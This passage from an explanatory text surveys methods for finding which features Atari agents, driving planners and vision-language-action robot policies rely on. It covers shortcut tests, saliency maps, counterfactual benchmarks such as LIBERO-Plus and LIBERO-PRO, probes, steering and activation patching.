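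When the researchers read the tree, they found that the agent chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball's vertical position with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 99.6%. The opponent's paddle may have been the more dependable signal, because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

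To see whether the deep agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing as before. The ball's path still determined where the agent's paddle had to be, but both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Nothing had suggested this beforehand in the deep agents, whose saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles as important.

A missing paddle makes the screen unlike anything in training, which alone might have confused the agents. That explanation is less plausible for the SCoBots, because their tree showed that they relied on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents won by 17.5 points on the normal game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They didn't need to know where the opponent was, because steep shots are hard for it to return anyway.

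This repair was possible because the agent had a list of objects that someone could edit. In the main experiments, the list came from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate, but a robot would have to detect objects with its cameras. The researchers simulated worse detection by dropping 5% of objects and adding noise to the positions. They tested this on SCoBots that kept the neural network instead of the tree, and these agents learned comparably well on eight of the nine games.

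Pong agents can also depend on their opponent's weaknesses. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, against the game's built-in opponent. After a few million steps, the agent had perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the board, which the built-in opponent cannot return, so its high score was partly due to that weakness. Agents trained against earlier versions of themselves beat the DQN agent by an average of 15 to 20 points in games to 21, although none had trained for much more than half as long.

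### Easier games, lower scores

The problem extends beyond Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on at least 33 Atari games. Because the games' source code isn't public, HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while it runs. In its version of Pong, for example, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, because the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value whenever the ball moves towards the agent.

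Most of the variations make a game easier. An agent that does worse on a harder game may lack the skill to play it, but one that does worse on an easier game probably never learned the skill its original score suggested. To check that the variations are easier, the researchers recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People's scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on 2 more, but fell slightly on Bank Heist and markedly on Ms. Pac-Man.

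The agents had trained for 200 million frames, only on the original games. The table gives their average scores before and after four of the changes. PPO is the algorithm Delfosse and colleagues used, and IMPALA combines large-scale parallel training with a more elaborate network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
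| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Blüml and colleagues compare games with different scoring by measuring how much a player's advantage over random play changes when a game is altered, as a share of the original advantage. In Pong, PPO lost about 85% of its advantage and IMPALA about 10%, while people gained 55%. Across 32 variations of 17 games, every type of agent lost some of its advantage on average.

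Some results were more favourable to the agents. IMPALA's average on the variations stayed above the level of professional game testers, though its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. But the testers' scores come from the original games, and some variations make points easier to earn. In one version of Asterix, even random play scores nine times as much as in the original. The SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. Changes of colour barely affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most changes to how a game plays still hurt their performance. Like people, agents sometimes benefited from a simplification. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000.

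A lower score on an easier game is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Pong result, because it can have other causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child. Delfosse and colleagues observed that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points. The agents may have perceived the game accurately but pursued a different goal from the one people assume. In Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, people also did worse, so those variations are not clear simplifications. The experiments show that a high score on one version of a game is a poor predictor of the score on a slightly different one. To find out which feature is responsible, researchers need a test aimed at that feature, such as hiding the opponent.

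### Driving by the speedometer

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy that brakes when the light is on will match the recordings closely. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the policy would never start braking. Extra information can make an imitator worse, because a policy trained with the light covered would have to learn from the pedestrian or the traffic ahead.

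A car's own motion can play a similar role to the light, because a driver's next few seconds usually resemble the last few. In 2023, many planners, the systems that compute a car's path, used both camera images and the car's ego status, meaning its own speed and acceleration. Researchers often tested them on recordings by comparing the planned path with the one the human driver took, so the planner's choices never affected what happened next. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that on such tests, a simple network that relied on ego status alone did about as well as planners that used both cameras and ego status, and better than planners that used cameras without it.

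The same work examined one planner, VAD, more closely. Altering the camera images changed its planned paths very little, but altering its speed reading changed them a lot. When the reading was set to 100 metres per second, the paths became wildly impractical. That speed is far outside ordinary driving, so the strange paths would prove little by themselves. It is more worrying that the images had so little effect by comparison. Speed is relevant to the task, since the right path depends on it. The mismatch was that VAD made so little use of the road, which any passenger would expect to matter most.

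Planners that did control a car, in the simulator CARLA, relied on a different input. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that nearly all the leading methods corrected their position in the lane through a strong tendency to steer towards the target point, a location on the planned route that the system receives as an input. If the car drifts sideways, heading for the next point brings it back, so it appears to be following the lane markings. But if the next point lay beyond a bend, heading straight for it would cut the corner, while a car following the markings would stay in its lane.

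### What a high score can rule out

A high score shows that a policy uses something that correlates with the right action in the test situations. Whether it shows more depends on which combinations of factors the test contains. In the two-lab example, a policy that looks only at the camera angle can score 100% if each lab has one instruction and one angle, so a perfect score on that test doesn't show whether a policy reads its instructions. If each lab has four instructions and four angles, the camera-only policy can at best identify the lab and guess among four tasks, which gives a score of 25%. A perfect score on this second test therefore shows that a policy uses more than the camera angle.

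A policy could still get a perfect score on the pool by using the camera angle to tell which lab it is in and the instruction to choose among that lab's four tasks. It would then do the wrong task if given one of the second lab's instructions with the first lab's camera angle. Testing every instruction from every angle would reveal this mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the policy relies on lighting or background if those stayed the same throughout.

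A higher score also does not mean that a policy uses better features. On the original Pong, DQN won by 19 points and IMPALA by only 9. Anyone who chose DQN for its higher score would have picked an agent that lost by 15 when the opponent stood still, while IMPALA still won by 6.

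## Checking which features a robot uses by changing what it sees

Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong because a readable decision tree had led them to suspect that the policy relied on it. Most policies are neural networks with no such tree, so an investigator needs another way to find suspicious features before testing them. The simplest methods alter the input and record how the output changes, without examining the policy's internals. Some alter small patches of the image, and others alter whole factors of the scene, such as the position of a cup.

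### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made these maps for agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. They blurred the screen one patch at a time and measured how much each blur changed the agent's output.

For a frame $I_t$, they first made a blurred copy of the entire frame, $A(I_t)$. For each location (*i*, *j*) they then built a mask $M(i,j)$, which gives every pixel a weight close to 1 near that location and close to 0 far from it. The altered frame mixes the two images according to the mask:

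$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a soft smudge at (*i*, *j*). A grey square would have been simpler, but it would add edges and colour that the network might respond to. A smudge over the ball in Pong mostly makes the ball's position less certain.

The saliency of the location is

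$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame smudged. $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities. If a smudge changes the logits of two actions from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the saliency is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues computed this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 smudges for an 80-by-80 frame.

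A high score doesn't always mean that the patch affects the action. A change in the logits from (2, 0) to (3, 1) also scores 1, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the resulting maps were sharper.

One of their agents beat Pong's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed that while the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was salient and almost nothing else was, not even the ball. After the agent hit the winning shot, the ball became salient instead. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions.

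The later maps from Delfosse and colleagues marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like sound reasons for moving a paddle, although those agents could not play without seeing the opponent. The two sets of maps came from different agents, so both could be accurate. But in the formula for the earlier maps, the smudge covers only the latest frame, and the agent also had a memory of past frames. It could have followed the ball from memory and still produced a map with no saliency on the ball.

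### Where, but not why

Even an accurate map doesn't show how the network uses a salient region. The opponent's paddle might be salient to a Pong agent because the agent aims away from it, which is good play, or because the agent uses it to guess where the ball is, which is the shortcut. Similarly, if a map of the pottery arm marked the cup, the arm could be responding to the crack, the glaze or the shape of the handle.

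A region can also matter without being salient. When the arm that discards any cup that is cracked or on a blue tray sees a cracked cup on a blue tray, blurring only the crack doesn't change the decision, because the tray is still blue. Blurring only the tray doesn't change it, because the cup is still cracked. If the arm gives the same "discard" output whenever either condition holds, both regions get a saliency of zero, although the arm uses both.

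Saliency maps are better at revealing a shortcut when it occupies its own part of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the move a strong agent would make. They trained some agents to imitate the strong agent with these hints, and control agents to do the same with random values in those pixels. All of the agents reached at least human-level scores. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

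They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 48% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35% chose the control. With maps, the figures were 26% and 58%. This was an easy version of the problem, though, because the shortcut was a visible row of dots and the students had an agent without it for comparison.

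### Putting the maps to the test

Many saliency methods use the network's gradient instead of smudging parts of the image. The gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and some methods then process it to make the picture cleaner. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the resulting pictures depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, which destroys what the network has learned. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised the wrong answers.

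Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the layers, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. These maps looked convincing because the photograph contained a bird, regardless of what the network was doing.

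*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified, the maps change when the network's weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a newer type of image network, and its maps also changed considerably. Passing this check shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that people will interpret the map correctly.

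In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three such explanations, using rewritten Atari games in which they could move the objects.

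In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, so people have inferred that the agents aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, expecting the saliency to move with the tunnel. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern.

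In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it every few steps, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's play worsened to differing degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly identified a feature that the agent used and no human player would steer by, but they gave little indication of which changes would hurt the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment.

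People who rely on maps alone may not form the right hypothesis. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built image networks with known shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, and confirmed each shortcut by adding it to images that lacked it. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that it might rely on a shortcut.

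Participants who didn't know about the shortcut gave the classifier a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who did know, only one method lowered the median to 2. It measures how strongly the predictions depend on a concept that the user names, so it helps only people who already suspect a particular shortcut. The saliency methods also tended to highlight the tag on networks that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, but the study with people gives little support for relying on them.

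### Designing a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes a factor that people can name, rather than a patch of pixels. An investigator lists the factors, decides which ones the correct action depends on, and runs the policy on scenes that differ in known ways. For the pottery arm, the factors might be the crack, the tray and the lamp. Combining two versions of each gives eight scenes.

Testing combinations of factors matters because changing one at a time can miss a dependence. Starting from a cracked cup on a blue tray, changing only the tray to white or only the cup to a sound one would not reveal that the arm responds to both, because it keeps the cup only when both change. The saliency map missed this for the same reason.

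But the number of combinations in a grid grows quickly as kinds of change are added. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested robot policies under 22 kinds of change at three strengths each, one at a time, and compared every run with an unaltered run of the same task. This took 13,200 altered runs per policy. A full grid, with each kind of change either absent or at one of the three strengths, would have 4²² combinations, about 17.6 trillion.

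Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, look at pairs of changes instead. Let $s_{11}$ be the success rate with both changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, $s_{00}$ the rate with neither, and Σ the sum of the four. Their measure of interaction is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{\Sigma} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{\Sigma^2}$$

Δ is zero when the second change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the first is present. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% under a new lamp and 60% on a new tabletop. If the two changes did not interact, it would succeed 40% of the time with both, since 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4. If it instead succeeds 10% of the time, Δ is about −0.06, and testing the lamp and tabletop separately would have overstated how well the robot copes with both.

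The other requirement is to check both that the action stays the same when an irrelevant factor changes and that it changes when a relevant one does. A policy that ignores its input can pass a test of irrelevant factors alone. Fei and colleagues found this problem with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that succeeded on 97% of ordinary tasks and 82% when they reworded the instructions. The 82% was weak evidence that the model understood language, because deleting the instruction altogether made almost no difference on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup anyway.

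It also helps to record what the robot does when it fails. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repeated the test in which Xing and colleagues swapped camera angles between groups of tasks. Their baseline VLA never completed the task in the instruction, but it scored 0.73 out of 1 for doing the task that had gone with that camera angle in training. Without the second score, the failures might have meant only that it could not handle an unfamiliar view.

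### Scores on altered scenes

LIBERO's ordinary test gives robots the tasks they trained on, with objects moved only slightly. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), recent scores cluster between 97% and 99%. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, scored 91.7% without training a policy. Their method found similar moments in the demonstrations and copied the movements that followed.

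LIBERO-Plus makes 10,030 variants of these tasks through seven kinds of change, which affect the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of objects. In the original 2025 tests, a new viewpoint cut the success rate of one VLA, UniVLA, from 95% to 4%, and a new starting pose cut π0's from 94% to 7%. Changes to lighting and background usually did less harm, partly because some robots also had a camera on the wrist. With the main camera blacked out, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

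Scores have since risen a lot. Among policies trained only on the original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall on the LIBERO-Plus leaderboard, while *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.0%. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a policy that scores 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO, and identifies viewpoint and starting pose as the remaining weaknesses. But the score of Grachev and colleagues' copying method dropped less than that of any policy they compared it with, so a small drop on LIBERO-Plus does not show that a robot has understood the task.

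*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes changes that call for a different movement, such as swapping the positions of objects or asking for a different task in the same scene. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on the ordinary LIBERO benchmark but fell to zero on these changes. In videos, when the instruction named a bottle of salad dressing but the researchers had put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle entirely, it reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's movement.

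The table gives more recent success rates under these two changes, averaged over the four groups of tasks. The figures for π0.5, the successor to π0, come from Zhou and colleagues. The others come from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

| Policy | Different task, same scene | Objects' positions swapped |
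|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 47.8% | 42.3% |
| Reasoning model trained in simulation | 57.4% | 57.5% |

π0.5 succeeds about 96% of the time when LIBERO-PRO rewords the instruction or changes how objects look, so it passes the tests of stability and fails the tests of responsiveness. The reasoning model is more even, with 60% to 73% on the same two changes. Positions are no longer an obstacle for every policy. *RageVLA* (2026), which trained on altered images, reports at least 94% on one group of tasks with swapped positions.

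In LIBERO-MOR, the newest of these benchmarks, seven policies scored between 79% and 97% on unaltered tasks and averaged between 40% and 63% across the altered ones. Failures can be specific to one kind of change. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, kept about two thirds of its normal success under most changes of wording, but almost none when the instruction also contained distracting text. Not every drop points to a shortcut. Chen and colleagues also covered part of the image, delayed the robot's commands and made instructions ambiguous, and these changes could make even a robot that relies on the right features fail.

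### A score that needs no robot

Measuring a policy's success rate takes thousands of runs, and the rate depends on the policy's dexterity as well as on which features it uses. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) propose an offline measure, GroundFscore, that compares the movements a policy predicts before and after an edit to the scene or the instruction. A null edit, such as placing a decoy away from the arm's path or paraphrasing the instruction, should leave the movement unchanged. A causal edit, such as moving the target or naming another object, should change it by a known amount $\Delta a^\star$, which they get from two recordings of an expert starting from the same state.

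With $\pi(o)$ the movement predicted for an observation *o*, $e(o)$ the edited observation and $a^\star$ the expert's original movement, the two components are

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o)\rVert}{\lVert a^\star\rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_{\text{causal}}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o),\, \Delta a^\star\rangle}{\lVert \Delta a^\star\rVert^2}\right]$$

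*R* is how much the policy moves when it shouldn't. *S* is the fraction of the required change that it makes, since the angle brackets pick out the part of its response that goes in the required direction. After limiting both to between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues combine them:

$$GF = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

Suppose a cup moves 10 cm to the left and the predicted movement shifts 6 cm to the left, so *S* is 0.6. If a decoy shifts the movement by a fifth of its normal size, *R* is 0.2 and the score is 0.69. A policy that ignores the camera has a perfect *R* of 0, but its *S* and score are also 0. Unlike the average change from the swap test, the score does not count a response in the wrong direction. However, *S* ignores error perpendicular to the cup's shift, so a movement that shifts 6 cm to the left and 8 cm forward also gets an *S* of 0.6.

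Liu and colleagues scored policies on 100 observations from a real pick-and-place task, with separate scores for visual, language and motor shortcuts. The motor edits tested whether the robot would lift its gripper even after closing it on nothing. A version of π0.5 trained on their demonstrations scored 0.28 for visual shortcuts, 0.24 for language and 0.19 for motor. Doubling the demonstrations raised its success rate from 42% to 48% but barely changed the three scores. Removing the wrist camera made the robot much less likely to reach for a decoy, which would have looked like progress on a test of stability alone. But the robot then chose the object in the instruction only 48% of the time, down from 88%, and its visual score fell to 0.16.

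To check the measure, they compared it with failures on real trials designed to provoke the shortcuts. Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding these failures (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success, 0.44 for stability alone and 0.38 for responsiveness alone. This is good evidence that the score needs both stability and responsiveness. But all the policies were variants of π0.5 on one type of task, and the trials provoked the same kinds of shortcut that the edits were written to detect. It is untested whether the score would predict failures from a shortcut that nobody had in mind.

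### What changing the input cannot settle

That problem applies to every counterfactual test. A test of the crack, tray and lamp would miss an arm that responds to the shadow of the conveyor belt. Developers can also see from a published benchmark which factors to work on. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) notes that the designers of VLANeXt, a strong policy, chose its recipe based on success on LIBERO-Plus. A high score on that benchmark is good evidence of how a policy handles those seven kinds of change, but weaker evidence of how it handles other kinds. Saliency maps can help extend the list, as the score display in Amidar shows, because nobody has to name a factor beforehand.

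Edits may also create scenes that the robot would never encounter. Smudges and blacked-out cameras produce images unlike anything in training, so an odd response to them is weak evidence about ordinary use. Some edits even make the task impossible, and failure then has nothing to do with the robot's features. *RageVLA*, for example, counted LIBERO-PRO scenes as infeasible when the object started beyond the arm's reach or the basket was off the table.

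Some edits change more than they should, which Atrey and colleagues call "fat-hand" interventions. Moving a cup also changes its shadow, its distance from other objects and the path the arm has to take. Even in a simulator, changing one factor can change another. *ELMO* (2026) points out that in LIBERO-Plus, the instruction for a task with a new camera angle can contain text from the file name, such as a camera identifier. A policy that failed on such a task might have failed because of the new view or the extra text. Restoring the original instruction fixed this problem, but a researcher with a real robot can't always restore one factor without disturbing another.

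## Checking which features a robot uses by looking inside the network

An investigator with access to a policy's network can change its internal activity directly, without changing the scene in front of the robot. As a vision-language-action (VLA) model processes an image and an instruction, each layer produces an activation vector, a long list of numbers, for each image patch, word and part of the upcoming action. Some methods only read these vectors, which can show that a feature can be decoded from them. Other methods change the vectors while the robot is working, which can show that the policy uses the feature.

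Much of this research concerns π0.5, which has two connected parts. A vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the movement.

### Probes

To train a probe, an investigator picks a property, such as the height of the gripper, and runs the policy on many situations in which its value is known. At one layer, the investigator records the activation vector *x* for each situation, then fits weights *W* and an offset *b* so that

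$$\hat y = W^\top x + b$$

comes as close as possible to the true value. The last step is to check the probe on situations left out of the fitting.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of four VLAs. The probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They were worse at recovering the command the robot was about to issue. The researchers point out that predicting these values from a network's activity does not show that anyone can use the activity to steer the robot.

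A network can also encode a distinction that doesn't affect its behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave policies several kinds of instruction, including ordinary ones, negated ones and none at all. A probe on the late layers of each VLA could identify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

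A probe also finds only the property somebody chose to look for. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that probes alone do not supply a set of features for comparing one model with another.

### Steering

Steering means changing the activity while the robot is working and watching what it does. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to choose the change. If the probe's reading is below the desired range, which starts at $y_{\min}$, they add

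$$u = (y_{\min}-\hat y)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every activation vector at that layer. This is the smallest change that brings the reading into range. Suppose a probe with weights (3, 4) reads the gripper's height as 0.10 metres, and the user wants at least 0.20. The squared length of *W* is 25, so *u* is (0.012, 0.016), which raises the reading by exactly 0.10. If the reading is already in range, they add nothing.

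The formula guarantees the reading inside the network but not the robot's behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the behaviour on a real arm that had to pick up a mug of coffee. The unmodified π0.5 took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 runs. In the other runs it took the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Rewording the instruction raised the share of handle grasps to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%. When the arm had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, it chose the banana in 52% of runs without steering and in all 50 runs with it. They stress that the method does not guarantee safety.

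These results show that activity along the probe's direction can control the choice, but the policy may not normally make the choice that way. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to the 50 runs of the unmodified policy, only seven of which had a handle grasp. The probe may therefore have picked up something else that those seven runs shared, such as a lower approach.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered vision-language-action models (VLAs) without any labelled runs, using the language model inside each VLA. In one type of layer, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's activity, scaled by how active the neuron is, and that vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely. The researchers listed the top words for each neuron and grouped neurons whose words had a similar meaning,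 such as "fast" in one group or "up" in another. They then steered the model by holding a whole group at a constant level of activity.

One study compared groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons in OpenVLA with groups of "slow" ones in simulation. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups. This is surprising, because training on robot data never taught the network what its action outputs mean in words. The method may not work well for other choices, such as where to grasp an object. When Buurmeijer and colleagues tried it, handle grasps rose to 38%, but on a simulated wine bottle the share of runs with the preferred grasp fell from 28% to 3%. Their own method raised that share to 73%.

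### Copying activity from one task into another

In activation patching, an investigator records the activity from one run, copies it into another and checks which behaviour comes with it. Grant and colleagues extended this from a single step to whole episodes. They recorded a policy successfully doing task A. They then put it in a different scene, told it to do task B, and at every moment *t* overwrote its activity in the chosen layers with the recording:

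$$H^{B}_t \leftarrow H^{A}_t$$

They reasoned that if the activity represents the task as a concept, the policy should adapt the task to the objects in the new scene, and if it represents a stored movement, the arm should follow its old path from task A.

The experiments covered more than 420,000 episodes in four simulated benchmarks, including tests with altered instructions and silenced parts of the network. The five VLAs, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, range from 450 million to 7 billion parameters. The sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions and was meant as a control, but injection left its actions unchanged, so it provides no evidence either way.

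For the main test on π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They then compared the direction of the resulting movement with recordings of task A and task B. π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

These rates leave out close calls, in which the movement resembled both recordings about equally. The table also gives rates that include them. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, those rates come from comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's commands, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rates.

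| Policy | Followed task A, close calls left out | Followed task A, close calls included | Still succeeded at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Injection ruined task B for every policy in the table, but it redirected only some of them to task A. As a control, Grant and colleagues injected random activity of the same size into π0.5. The movement was closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. X-VLA's 52.8% is not much higher, although the researchers ran this control only on π0.5. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines 78.6% for injection into its action expert and 25.6% for injection into its vision-language network.

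For π0.5, disruption alone clearly does not explain the effect. But the measure is loose because it compares directions rather than whole paths. In a smaller test, shuffling the order of the recorded steps lowered the rate only from 100% to 87%. When the researchers compared the shapes of whole paths, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to task A, but on the longest tasks only 46% were.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, a UR10e, with a version of π0.5 trained further on 335 demonstrations. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting activity from a block-stacking run made the arm reach for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When the instruction was to stack blocks, injecting activity from a toy run made the arm complete the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and it failed in the rest after missing its grasp on the toy. The arm never did the other task without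 injection, and did so in 1 of 48 runs with random activity.

Grant and colleagues then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the activity again. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper on empty air or on the wrong block if one was there, and opened it again. They conclude that the policy holds "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

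### What a replay can show

The method almost guarantees the result on the real arm. π0.5 generates a movement by refining random numbers in several steps, and the activity in the last layers determines each refinement. Grant and colleagues report that if they overwrite those layers and also reuse the recorded run's random numbers, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. They reused those numbers on the real arm, so the cameras could no longer influence the movement. The arm was in effect playing back a recording, which took it to the old position regardless of where the object was.

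Any policy would do the same under this treatment, including one that normally finds objects by sight. Suppose the pottery arm's policy locates a cup by sight and passes a movement to its last layers. Copying the activity of those layers into a later run would send the arm to where the first cup stood. The injection alone shows that the late activity is enough to produce the movement and that nothing after it corrects for the scene, but not how the policy chose the movement.

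To find out whether the robot uses an object's position, an investigator has to move the object without altering the network's activity. When Grant and colleagues did this on the real arm, it reached for the object in its new place. This version of π0.5 therefore uses the object's position, at least for shifts of 10 to 15 centimetres.

The evidence from simulation suggests the opposite. In the perturbation benchmarks, swapping objects' positions sharply reduced π0.5's success. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object named in the instruction, with the scene fixed, did not significantly change where the gripper ended up. They also found that, on one task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive range but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. The simulated policy may well rely on stored positions, but these tests are better evidence for that than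 the injections are.

Patching is more informative about a policy's normal behaviour when it changes an early layer, because the later layers still have to process the scene. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words in scenes that offered several possible goals, and π0.5 did the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. Adding a single direction, computed from runs with the true instruction, to the activity at an early layer of the backbone raised this to 113, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 for the true instruction. π0.5 still had to locate the objects and plan the movement itself, so this is good evidence that it uses the goal named in the instruction when the scene allows several goals.

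### Splitting activity into features

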